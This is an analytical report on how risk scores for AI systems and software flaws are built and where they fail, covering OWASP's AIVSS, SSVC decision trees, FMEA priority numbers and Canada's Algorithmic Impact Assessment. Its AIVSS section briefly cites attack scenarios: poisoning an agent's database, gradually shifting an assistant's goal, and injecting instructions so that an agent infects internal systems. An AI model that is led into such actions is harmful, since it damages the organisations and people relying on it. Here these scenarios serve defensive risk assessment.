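The sum treats very different features as equal. An agent gets 1 for tools if it has broad, high-authority tools for cloud systems and databases. It gets 0.5 for memory if it remembers only the current session, and 0.5 for context if it uses narrow signals such as a user's location. The powerful tools therefore raise the score by as much as the short memory and the location data together.

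OWASP counts "partial" as 0.5, though the word would fit 0.3 or 0.6 equally well. The choice can change a flaw's band as well as its score, so it matters even to users who look only at the bands. In one of OWASP's worked examples, an employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent relies on. Three of the ten features are partial, and the flaw scores 8.9, or "high". If "partial" counted as 0.6, the score would be 9.0, or "critical". In another example, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal, and the flaw scores 7.1, also "high". If "partial" counted as 0.3, it would score 6.9, or "medium".

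### Gates

A gate is a minimum score that one component must reach, regardless of the other components' scores. If the company required an effectiveness score of at least 60, System A would fail with 40 and System B would pass with 75. If the company also kept the composite cut-off of 67, it would release neither system, because System B's composite score is 65.

Lonkar proposes gates for software that reads financial documents. The software must reach a minimum average score and keep its error rate below a set limit for each kind of critical information, such as amounts, account identifiers, currencies and plus or minus signs. Lonkar would allow a composite score to rank systems that have passed the gates, but "it should not determine feasibility". The limits must be set before anyone sees the test results.

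A gate needs strong evidence, because a short test without errors doesn't show that errors are rare. Lonkar therefore compares the limit with an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest error rate that remains plausible after the test. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the number of cases needed to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than a limit η is:

**n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − η)**

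Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 5% takes 59 error-free cases. A 1% limit takes 299, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. Adding gates increases the number of cases each one needs, because every gate gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Lonkar lists seven gates as examples. For 95% confidence in all seven together, with the permitted 5% chance of a false pass divided equally among them, each gate would need about 4,940 error-free cases at the 0.1% limit.

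The cases also have to be independent. Two hundred invoices from one supplier may all use the same template, so the software could read every one correctly and then fail on another supplier's.

Gates can reject good systems too. Suppose System A may make wrong refunds in no more than 1% of cases, and its true error rate is 0.5%. It would still have a 78% chance of failing a test that allows no errors in 299 cases. A longer test could allow a few errors, but it would cost more to run. And a gate at 60 fails a system that scores 59 and passes one that scores 60, even if the difference is only variation in one assessor's judgment.

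### Profiles

A profile reports each component's score separately. System A's profile is 95 for implementation, 40 for effectiveness, 50 for exposure and 100 for compliance. The weak effectiveness score is obvious, and nobody has to justify a set of weights. Lonkar recommends a profile with ten parts, including how well the software reads text, reconstructs tables and estimates its own uncertainty.

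The disadvantage is that profiles rarely produce a ranking. One system is clearly better than another only if it scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. With four independent components and no ties, this would happen in only one pair in eight. In practice the components are usually correlated, so it would happen more often, but neither System A nor System B is clearly better than the other.

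Profiles for 200 systems would contain 800 numbers. An executive would have to combine them mentally, and Dawes found that people do this inconsistently. A company could print the lowest component beside each composite score, so that System A appeared as "68, effectiveness 40". This would take almost no extra space, and readers would at least know which component to examine.

### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the formula with a series of questions. The best-known example in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to fix a software flaw. According to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019, and CISA developed its own version in 2020.

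The first three questions in CISA's tree are whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control of the software. The fourth is how much the flaw matters to essential services and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" and "Track*" mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior leaders.

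This is the part of the tree for flaws that attackers are already exploiting:

| Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

A medium-impact flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control leads to "Act". The same flaw would lead to "Track" if there were no sign of exploitation and no public method for exploiting it.

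The tree never adds or multiplies the answers, so it avoids the ordinal problem. It can also prevent a low answer from offsetting a high one where that would be dangerous. For example, if a flaw could do irreversible harm to the public, such as causing several deaths, its impact is high even if the software is unimportant to essential services.

Someone still has to choose a decision for every combination of answers. *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance*, from CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's centre for handling software flaws, suggests writing one row per combination, so that a colleague can object to a specific row, such as row 16. Disagreements are much easier to find this way than in an argument over whether a weight should be 0.25 or 0.30. But each row is still a judgement, and writing it down doesn't show that following it reduces harm.

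Trees also grow quickly. CISA's has 36 combinations. An early SSVC tree had 225 rows for only four decisions, so analysts spent time gathering evidence for distinctions that didn't affect the result. CERT/CC suggests that a four-decision tree with more than 60 rows may be too big. A tree with few results leaves many ties. If 70 of a company's 200 AI systems ended up under "Attend", the company would need another way to decide which to fix first.

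Missing evidence is also a problem. CISA's tree has no "unknown" answer, so analysts make the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA says this requires reliable historical evidence, which few companies have for AI agents.

The company could build a small decision tree for its own systems, with three levels of safeguard effectiveness, three levels of exposure and a yes/no question about legal breaches, which gives 18 combinations. One rule might hold back any system with weak safeguards and at least medium exposure. That rule would stop System A, however many safeguards it had installed.

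### Estimates in probabilities and money

The most ambitious alternative estimates the harm directly instead of using ratings. Krisper recommends giving each uncertain quantity a range or a probability distribution. A computer draws values from these ranges and distributions thousands of times, calculates the loss each time and plots how often the loss exceeds each amount. Managers compare the resulting plot, called a loss exceedance curve, with the losses they are willing to accept.

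Suppose System A's ordinary mistakes cost the retailer $72,000 a year in wrong refunds, and there is a 5% chance each year that an attacker will use the agent to steal $400,000. The expected annual loss is $72,000 + $20,000, or $92,000. But the board will accept no more than a 1% chance of losing over $250,000 in a year, and the 5% chance of theft exceeds that limit.

Halving the ordinary mistakes would save the company $36,000 a year but leave the 5% chance of a large theft unchanged. Requiring a person to approve large refunds might reduce that chance to 1%. This would save only $16,000 a year on average, before the cost of the approvals, but it would bring the system within the board's limit. The composite score could not show this difference, because both improvements would raise effectiveness.

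Loss estimates can also show when human review is worth its cost. Lonkar compares the expected loss from accepting an AI system's output with the cost of checking it and the loss from errors the reviewer misses. Review is cheaper on average when:

**q < 1 − r − c ÷ L**

Here q is the probability that the output is correct, r is the probability that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If a review costs $2 and leaves errors in 5% of cases, a $30 refund is worth reviewing when the agent is less than about 88% likely to be right. The threshold is about 95% for a $500 refund, and a $2 refund is never worth reviewing.

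The retailer may have good records of wrong refunds but no basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 10% for the theft, and whether the system passes depends on that choice. Lonkar advises using monetary estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise reporting how often errors occur and how severe they are.

In *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) objects to the common defence of matrices that quantitative information is "scarce or nonexistent", because ratings of likelihood and impact also have all the usual shortcomings of subjective judgement. A company that guesses "between 1% and 10%" at least shows how little it knows, and its guess is easier to prove wrong than a rating of 3 out of 5 because the company can later compare it with what happened.

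Money is a worse measure for System B. Qualified people whom the screener wrongly rejects bear most of the loss, while the company's estimate may include only lawsuits and the cost of missing good candidates. The screener could therefore do a lot of harm and still have a low expected loss. An estimate of how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects out of every thousand would describe the harm better, but the company could not compare that number directly with System A's losses in dollars.

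## How priority multipliers are set

Some scoring schemes apply a priority multiplier, a factor that moves a system or flaw up or down a company's repair queue according to its risk.

Severity is how bad the consequences of a flaw could be, priority is its place in the order of fixes, and urgency is how soon someone has to act. Suppose fraudsters discover that System A, the customer-service agent, will refund the same $5 delivery fee twice. The flaw is minor, but the retailer loses money every hour. Suppose also that System B, the hiring screener, wrongly rejects people who have changed their names. That flaw is far more severe, but it will harm nobody until the next hiring round starts in three months. The company could sensibly fix the refunds first, as long as it fixes the screener before then.

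A priority multiplier usually combines these three judgements into one number, whereas software security has a separate tool for each. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. Organizations use CISA's decision tree to decide how soon to fix a flaw.

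### Multiplying the shortfall

In the basic formula, a higher composite score means a safer system. If the company multiplied System A's score of 68 by 1.5 because the agent handles money, the result would be 102, which looks better than perfect. The multiplier should instead act on the shortfall, which is 100 minus the composite score:

**priority = (100 − S) × multiplier**

The tiers below are illustrative.

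| Raw exposure | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–39 | 1.0 |
| 40–69 | 1.5 |
| 70–100 | 2.0 |

Both systems have a raw exposure of 50 and a multiplier of 1.5. System A's shortfall of 32 becomes a priority of 48, and System B's shortfall of 35 becomes 52.5. System B is still first in the queue, because multiplying both shortfalls by the same number cannot change their order.

Priorities range from 0 to 200, so the company cannot compare them with its release cut-off of 67. It could cap them at 100, but then every top-tier system with a shortfall of 50 or more would have the same priority.

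### Counting exposure twice

Suppose the retailer lets System A issue much larger refunds, and its raw exposure rises from 50 to 80. Its reversed exposure score falls by 30 points. With a weight of 0.25, this lowers the composite score by 7.5 points to 60.5 and raises the shortfall to 39.5. System A also moves into the top tier, so its priority becomes 39.5 × 2.0, or 79. With the old multiplier, it would have been 59.25.

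The same change in exposure therefore raises the priority twice. Of the 31-point increase, 11.25 points come from the larger shortfall and 19.75 from the new tier. If the company allows 30 days for repairs at a priority of 50 or more and 7 days at 75 or more, the double counting shortens the deadline from 30 days to 7.

The simplest remedy is to remove exposure from the composite score and keep it only in the multiplier. The other three weights, scaled up to total 1, become 0.40 for implementation, 0.40 for effectiveness and 0.20 for compliance. System A then scores 74 and has a shortfall of 26. Its priority rises from 39 to 52 when its exposure worsens, an increase of a third instead of nearly two-thirds. The company would have to reset its deadlines because all the priorities would change.

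Tiers also make priority scores jump at their boundaries. Under the revised formula, System A would have a priority of 39 at a raw exposure of 69 and 52 at 70, though few assessors could defend a one-point difference in exposure. A sliding multiplier, such as 1 plus raw exposure divided by 100, would give priorities of 43.9 and 44.2.

### How AIVSS raises a score

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for security flaws in AI agents, applies one multiplier for threats and another for safeguards. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Ken Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Higher scores mean more risk, so AIVSS doesn't need to convert them into shortfalls.

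The calculation starts with the flaw's CVSS score, which serves as the base. The assessor then rates ten features of the agent from 0 to 1:

- how far it acts without human approval
- how powerful its tools are
- whether instructions in ordinary language control it
- how much it relies on information about its surroundings
- how unpredictable it is
- how hard its decisions are to trace
- how long it remembers
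- whether it can change identity or role
- how much it works with other agents
- whether it can modify itself

The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the formula fills:

**uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier**

**AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor**

| Evidence of attacks | Threat multiplier | Safeguards | Mitigation factor |
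|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 1.00 | None or weak | 1.00 |
| A working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists | 0.97 | Partial | 0.83 |
| No known exploit | 0.50 | Strong | 0.67 |

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which then uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and the features add up to 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.52, which raises the flaw's score to 9.9.

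The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, almost as high as for a flaw under active attack. OWASP's reasoning is that attacks on agents are often just sentences, and that attackers can use AI to turn a written description of a flaw into a working exploit. This seems right, but the multiplier acts only on the uplift, so it barely changes the scores of severe flaws. Without a known exploit, the tool-misuse flaw would still score 9.7. The flaw that lets an attacker gradually change an assistant's goal would drop from 7.1 to 4.7, because its base score is only 2.1.

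The uplift fills a share of the gap between the base score and 10. This keeps the total from exceeding 10, but it also makes the base score matter less as agents become more capable. With the features of the tool-misuse agent and the default threat multiplier, the uplift fills 87% of the gap, so a flaw with a base score of 1.0 would score 8.9, in the "high" band. If an agent had full marks for all ten features and attackers were exploiting the flaw, the total would be 10 regardless of the base score.

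OWASP interprets a large uplift as a sign that the main risk comes from how a company has deployed the agent. For such flaws, it recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the patch. Restricting the agent can also lower the final score more. For the goal-changing flaw, halving the base score would lower the final score from 7.1 to 6.7, while reducing the score for the agent's features from 6.5 to 3 would lower it to 4.4. A company might still prefer the patch if the assistant needs its memory and independence to be useful.

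The formula has changed substantially between versions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the base score and the features before applying the multipliers. One threat with a base score of 8.9 and features adding up to 5 scored 6.7, which is "medium" and lower than its base score. Under version 0.8, the same ratings would give 9.4, which is "critical". A company's risk scores could rise sharply when it switches versions, even if its agents haven't changed.

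### The ceiling for strong safeguards

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, including the base. The tool-misuse flaw's score falls from 9.9 to 8.2 with partial safeguards and to 6.6 with strong ones.

An AIVSS score is at most 10 before mitigation, and strong safeguards multiply it by 0.67. A flaw with strong safeguards can therefore score no more than 6.7, which falls in the medium band (4.0 to 6.9). An assessor who rates the safeguards "strong" rules out a "high" or "critical" rating, however bad the flaw's consequences. Rating them "partial" caps the score at 8.3, which rules out "critical".

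OWASP rates seven of its ten worked examples critical and three high, assuming no mitigation. With strong safeguards, all ten would be medium. In one example, false data leads an autonomous agent to shut down a city's water supply. The same safeguards would lower the score for this example from 9.2 to 6.1. Because OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, it would then have the same priority as a flaw that scored 4.0.

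OWASP set a floor of 0.67, arguing that no safeguard can remove all the risk that an agent's abilities add. It calls the number a "provisional anchor" that the framework's designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. The argument for a floor is sound, but it doesn't explain the choice of 0.67. At 0.70, the worst flaws would score 7.0 instead of 6.7 and stay in the high band.

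The same factor can also give a safeguard too little credit. If a safeguard reliably stopped 99% of attacks, the expected harm would fall by far more than a third. The rare attacks that succeeded could still be catastrophic, and a single multiplier cannot show both the drop in expected harm and the severity of those attacks. OWASP's maximum reduction of 33% is still more than twice the 15% that Canada's government tool allows.

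OWASP allows safeguards to be rated "strong" only if they are effective, validated and consistently enforceable in real operating conditions and, where applicable, block the action if they fail. Without evidence that the safeguards materially reduce the risk, the assessor must use a multiplier of 1.00. The result still depends on how strictly the assessor applies this standard, since a lenient assessor can move a flaw down two bands.

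Some safeguards can also lower a score twice. An agent with strict guardrails gets 0.5 instead of 1 for unpredictability, and the guardrails may also count as mitigation. For the goal-changing flaw, the lower rating alone would reduce the score from 7.1 to 6.7. Adding credit for partial mitigation would reduce it to 5.6.

### Limiting the influence of context

In AIVSS, an agent's features can turn a minor flaw into a high-priority one. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company Sola Security, presents a formula that prevents this. The method ranks cloud assets such as databases, storage and user accounts, so that AI security assistants can give consistent answers about which ones need attention.

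They first calculate an asset's exposure from 0 to 1, using its faulty settings and the known routes by which an attacker could reach it. They then rate its context, also from 0 to 1, by how unusual its configuration is, how far a compromise could spread, how important it is to the business and how sensitive its data are. Context enters only through a multiplier:

**context multiplier = 1 + α × (2 × context − 1)**

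**score = exposure × context multiplier, up to a maximum of 1**

The parameter α limits how much context can change the score. If α is 0.3, the multiplier stays between 0.7 and 1.3, and a context value of 0.5 leaves the score unchanged.

The worked example is a storage folder that anyone on the internet can upload files to, and each upload triggers a program. Its exposure is 0.811 and its context is 0.73, which gives a multiplier of about 1.14 and a final score of 0.925. With the least important context, the same folder would score 0.57. An asset with no sign of exposure gets the minimum exposure of 0.05, so even the most important context could raise its score only to 0.065.

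This suits a repair queue, because an important system with nothing wrong has nothing to repair, but it is less suitable for deciding what to inspect. A vital database may show no exposure because it is secure or because nobody has scanned it, and either way it would rank near the bottom.

Engelberg and colleagues also tried to avoid double counting. Faulty settings and attack routes often reflect the same weakness, so they use the higher of the two scores instead of adding them. In the example, the settings score 0.647 and the attack route scores 0.811, so only the attack route's score is used. Some overlap remains in the context rating. Public access to the folder is one of the faulty settings, and broad access also raises the rating for data sensitivity. The potential spread of a compromise counts once on its own and again as part of business importance. The limits on the multiplier keep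 the effect of these overlaps small.

The formula for attack routes is designed to saturate, so that the first few routes matter much more than later ones:

**attack-route exposure = 1 − e^(−routes ÷ τ)**

τ (tau) controls how quickly the score approaches 1. The worked example uses a τ of 0.6, which gives one route a score of 0.811 and two routes 0.964. But in their tests, the researchers tried values from 3 to 15 and chose 7 as the baseline. With a τ of 7, one route scores 0.13. The faulty settings would then determine the folder's exposure, and its final score would fall from 0.925 to 0.74, which would lower its rating from "critical" to "medium". The baseline also fits poorly with the researchers' view that going from no viable routes to one is a significant change.

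The method was tested on 131,625 resources from one organisation. Only eight had a known attack route, which is very little evidence for choosing τ. The share of resources rated critical also depended on α, the strength of the context multiplier. Among resources with information about their business role or data, none was critical under the baseline severity weights when α was 0.20, while 0.9% were critical at 0.30 and 1.1% at 0.40. For 40,000 resources, a 1% share would mean 400 critical repairs.

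The researchers acknowledge that they had no incident records, so they cannot show that higher-scoring assets are more likely to be compromised. Their tests show that the formula behaves as they intended.

### Ranking repairs instead of systems

A company that knows which system is worst still has to choose what to do about it. Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, rank the possible controls instead. They track four aspects of an organisation's security: its exposure to attack, its ability to trace what happens on its systems, how attractive it is to attackers and how up to date its software is. After identifying the aspect with the most room for improvement, they score each control that could help:

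**score = coverage × severity × (1 + 0.25 × cross)**

Coverage measures how many of the serious gaps the control would address, on a scale from 0 to 1. Severity is the average severity of the affected problems, or the importance of the affected assets, on the same scale. Cross is the number of other aspects the control would improve, up to a maximum of 3, so the bonus cannot exceed 75%.

A control with a coverage of 0.6 and a severity of 0.9 scores 0.54 if it helps only one aspect. A control with a coverage of 0.4 and the same severity also scores 0.54 if it improves two other aspects, because the bonus multiplies its score of 0.36 by 1.5. A control with a coverage of 0 scores 0, whatever its bonus. The formula has no term for money or time, so a control that takes a day ranks level with an equally useful one that takes a year.

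Corona-Fraga and colleagues measure each gap from a target rather than from a perfect score. By default, a gap counts as serious if it exceeds 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the target for keeping software up to date is 0.90, a company at 0.65 has a serious gap and one at 0.75 doesn't.

The retailer could use this idea. Of System A's original shortfall of 32 points, 18 come from weak safeguards, 1.5 from missing ones and 12.5 from exposure. The company can't remove all 12.5 exposure points, because an agent that issues refunds will always have some exposure. If the targets were 60 for effectiveness and 90 for implementation, System A would fall 20 points short on effectiveness and meet the implementation target, so the team would know to improve the existing safeguards instead of installing more.

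### The Risk Priority Number

Engineers had similar problems with multiplied ratings long before anyone scored AI agents. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail and decides which to address first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes how carmakers did this. The team rated each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection in tests, then multiplied the three ratings to get a Risk Priority Number between 1 and 1,000.

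Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares two failures under this method:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk Priority Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill the customer | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Causes minor annoyance | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Inspectors would catch most cases of the first failure, but the few they missed could be fatal. If better inspection lowered its detection rating from 3 to 1, its Risk Priority Number would fall to 80, far below that of the annoyance. The old method guarded against this by requiring teams to address any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its Risk Priority Number. The method needed this gate because multiplying the ratings could rank the worst failures too low.

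The numbers were also less precise than they looked, because the three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. Unrelated failures often got the same number.

In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German car industry association, VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the Risk Priority Number with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). *White Paper FMEA* (2023), from VDA's quality centre, VDA QMC, lists the same change. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, introduced the Action Priority method in its *J1739* standard (2021).

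Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination in a table to get a high, medium or low priority. According to Quality Digest, the table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* explains that a team must identify action for a high priority and should do so for a medium one.

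The retailer's formula can produce the same kind of tie. A system that recommends drug doses, with a shortfall of 24 and a multiplier of 2.0, has a priority of 48, and so does a tool that formats reports, with a shortfall of 48 and a multiplier of 1.0. The small decision tree suggested earlier would distinguish between them because their exposure levels differ.

### Choosing the multipliers and cut-offs

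A company that keeps multipliers must decide how large to make them. A multiplier of 2.0 means that a shortfall of 20 in the top tier matters as much as a shortfall of 40 in the bottom tier. As with weights, managers would do better to discuss that trade-off than the multiplier itself.

Real consequences differ by much more than a factor of two. If the shortfall were proportional to the chance of an incident, and the multiplier to the harm it would cause, their product would be proportional to the expected harm. The multiplier for the drug-dosing system might then have to be thousands of times larger than the one for the formatting tool. But large multipliers make the shortfall almost irrelevant. If all shortfalls lie between 10 and 60, any multiplier more than six times that of the tier below ranks every system in the higher tier above every system in the lower one. That may be a reasonable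 policy, but the company could get the same result by sorting by tier and then by shortfall.

The cut-offs that turn scores into deadlines need as much care. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk-rating method, which is separate from AIVSS. Six threats were critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS, so a company that required critical flaws to be repaired within a week would have six urgent repairs or none, depending on the method it chose. The methods use different factors, such as the attacker's motive in OWASP's and whether the attack needs a user to do something in CVSS.

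Some deadlines don't depend on the score. The owner of System B, the screener, has until 2 December 2027 to meet the EU's high-risk requirements. The queue should show dates like this beside the priority, because raising the multiplier as the date approached would make the screener look more dangerous when only the time left had changed.

A company should also check how many systems fall into each band before it adopts the cut-offs. Seven of OWASP's ten AIVSS examples fall in the critical band, so a security team would often be unable to decide what to repair first from the bands alone. OWASP is developing SSVC decision trees to use alongside them. Similarly, if the retailer's team can repair only five systems a month, it cannot use a cut-off that gives forty systems a seven-day deadline.

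## How Canada's government tool gives credit for safeguards

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment takes either 15% or nothing off a system's score for safeguards, whereas AIVSS takes up to a third off a flaw's score if an assessor rates the safeguards strong. The Canadian assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete and publish before they use an automated system to make or support decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI.

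### Questions, points and levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes management rules for federal departments. Its official guide to the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, sets out the scoring as of May 2026.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
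| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fairness and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

A higher raw score means more risk. After any reduction, the tool converts the score into a percentage of 169 and assigns one of four levels: Level I for up to 25%, Level II for 26% to 50%, Level III for 51% to 75%, and Level IV for 76% or more.

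The level determines what the department has to do. These are some of the duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
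| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring a senior official's approval for Level I and II systems too. The government amended the directive in June 2025. As of May 2026, the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement still depended on the system's level. Other duties apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

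The impact level depends on much more than the impact questions, which carry fewer points than the data questions. A system with all 52 impact points and no others would score 30.8%, which is Level II. It would need about 75 of the other 117 points to reach Level IV, which the directive associates with irreversible and perpetual effects. A system that could do the worst harm covered by the questionnaire may therefore stay at Level III because its data and algorithm are simple.

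### What one mitigation point can change

If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score.

Suppose a department uses System B, the hiring screener, to sort applicants for government jobs. Its raw score is 88, or 52.1%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the calculation is:

**88 × 0.85 = 74.8, and 74.8 ÷ 169 = 44.3%**

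System B drops to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department could then let it reject applicants without a person making the final decision, and the head of the department would no longer have to approve it. With 61 points, System B would stay at Level III.

A single point can be easy to earn. Employment and Social Development Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, from an earlier version of the tool, shows that the department got one point for having a process to log when staff overrode the system. Such points have no effect on the level if the total is below the threshold of 62. A department with 10 mitigation points therefore gets the same result as one with 61, and one with 62 gets the same result as one with 77. A department could also reach 62 without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth 67 points.

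The reduction changes the level only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary:

| Change of level | Raw scores that can drop |
|---|---|
| II to I | 43–49 |
| III to II | 85–99 |
| IV to III | 127–149 |

The official ranges leave small gaps, such as the one between 25% and 26%, so in the table any score above 25%, 50% or 75% counts as the next level. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percent, each range in the table moves up by one point.

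Of the 127 whole-number scores above Level I, 45 (about 35%) can drop one level with mitigation credit, and none can drop two. A system with a raw score of 110 would stay at Level III even if its department earned every mitigation point.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that only a new assessment can change a project's level, and that carrying out the duties for that level does not. But departments have to repeat the assessment before launch, and some duties, such as training staff, also earn mitigation points. A Level III project near the boundary could therefore do what Level III requires, pass 62 mitigation points and be reassessed at Level II, where some of those duties no longer apply.

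### What earns mitigation points

The wording of the current questions appears in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). It contains 42 mitigation questions with set answers, one more than the tool scores. They can be sorted by what a favourable answer shows:

| What the answer shows | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A document or record exists, includes certain details or is public | 19 | A documented process for testing data for bias; an audit trail that identifies the system's version |
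| Someone carries out an activity, or the system has a certain feature | 23 | Consulting the people most affected; training staff about over-reliance on automation |
| A test or measurement reached a required result | 0 | None |

Four of the 19 questions about documents could also count as questions about activities, because they ask about a process for documenting or logging something, or about a process that must itself be documented. Moving them to the second row would change the counts to 15 and 27, but the last row would still be zero.

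In one question, the department reports whether it has taken steps to reduce bias while developing and testing the model. Suppose one department cuts the difference in error rates between two groups from 20 percentage points to 18, and another cuts it from 20 to 1. Both can answer yes, and they describe their metrics in a text box.

The risk questions come closer to requiring results. Before launch, a department that has tested its system on different groups of clients must report whether it found differences in performance and whether they are justified. But the questionnaire sets no limit on how large a difference may be. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

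Departments also earn points for safeguards they have only planned, because they first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many questions begin with "Will you". A promise to build an audit trail can therefore help lower the level that guides the design. Just before launch, departments complete a second assessment, in which they report whether the audit trail exists.

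### When the answer is unknown

The official instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This rule is strict for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but lenient for risk questions, because the lowest score means the least risk. Quadri's KYA instead adds risk when a data source is unknown.

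In the assessment from Employment and Social Development Canada, using data from several sources added 4 points to the raw score. If that question were still worth 4 points and System B's owner did not know the answer, the raw score would fall from 88 to 84, which is 49.7%, or Level II. That one unknown answer would lower System B's level as much as 62 mitigation points would.

The rule may do little harm at the design stage, when many details are undecided and the department will have to answer the questions again later. Some questions also have an "unsure" option, including the one about whether the training data are representative. For the rest, it would be safer to choose the highest-scoring option until the answer is known.

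### Three published assessments

None of these three assessments earned the reduction:

| Assessment | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and Social Development Canada, version 0.9.1 | 27 | 27 | 27 | II |
| Employment and Social Development Canada, version 0.10.0 | 30 | 29 | 30 | I |
| IRCC, 2023 | 52 | 35 | 52 | II |

IRCC (2023) comes from Canada's immigration department. Three assessments are too few to estimate how often departments earn the reduction, but on the 2026 scale the reduction would not have changed any of these levels. IRCC's score would have fallen to 44.2, or 26.2%, which is still Level II, and the other two would already be at Level I without it.

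Employment and Social Development Canada's two assessments, both titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, describe closely related machine-learning models, and the same official completed both. The models sort old recalculations of employment insurance claims by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The earlier assessment has the lower raw score but the higher level. If the percentage ranges were the same in both versions of the tool, the maximum raw score must have been below 108 in the earlier version and at least 118 in the later one. Adding questions to the tool can therefore lower a system's level even if the system has not changed.

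The later assessment also contains contradictory answers. The department answered that the system connects with other IT systems, which added 4 risk points. But it also claimed a mitigation point for using information in a closed system, which the form defines as having no connection to any other system. It gave the same paragraph about reducing a backlog as its answer to six questions, including why the effect on people's rights would be small. Level I systems do not need expert review, so the rules did not require anyone outside the project to look for these problems.

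The most informative evidence in the earlier assessment received no points. In a text box, the department wrote that about 10% of the claims would change and that its model identified "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of the model's "no change" labels were right, labelling every claim "no change" would have been just as accurate. The department also estimated that people wrongly denied a higher benefit by the model would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. Those figures describe the possible harm better than the single point the department recorded for "little to no impact" on people's economic interests.

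### Who checks the answers

Departments complete their own assessments. The online form for version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* told users that they could complete it as often as they liked and that the government would not see their answers. This helps a team explore different designs, but it also lets them find out which answers would lower the impact level.

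Expert review is the main check for Levels II to IV. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They do not have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest.

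A department that wrongly places its system at Level I is then exempt from the review that could have found the mistake.

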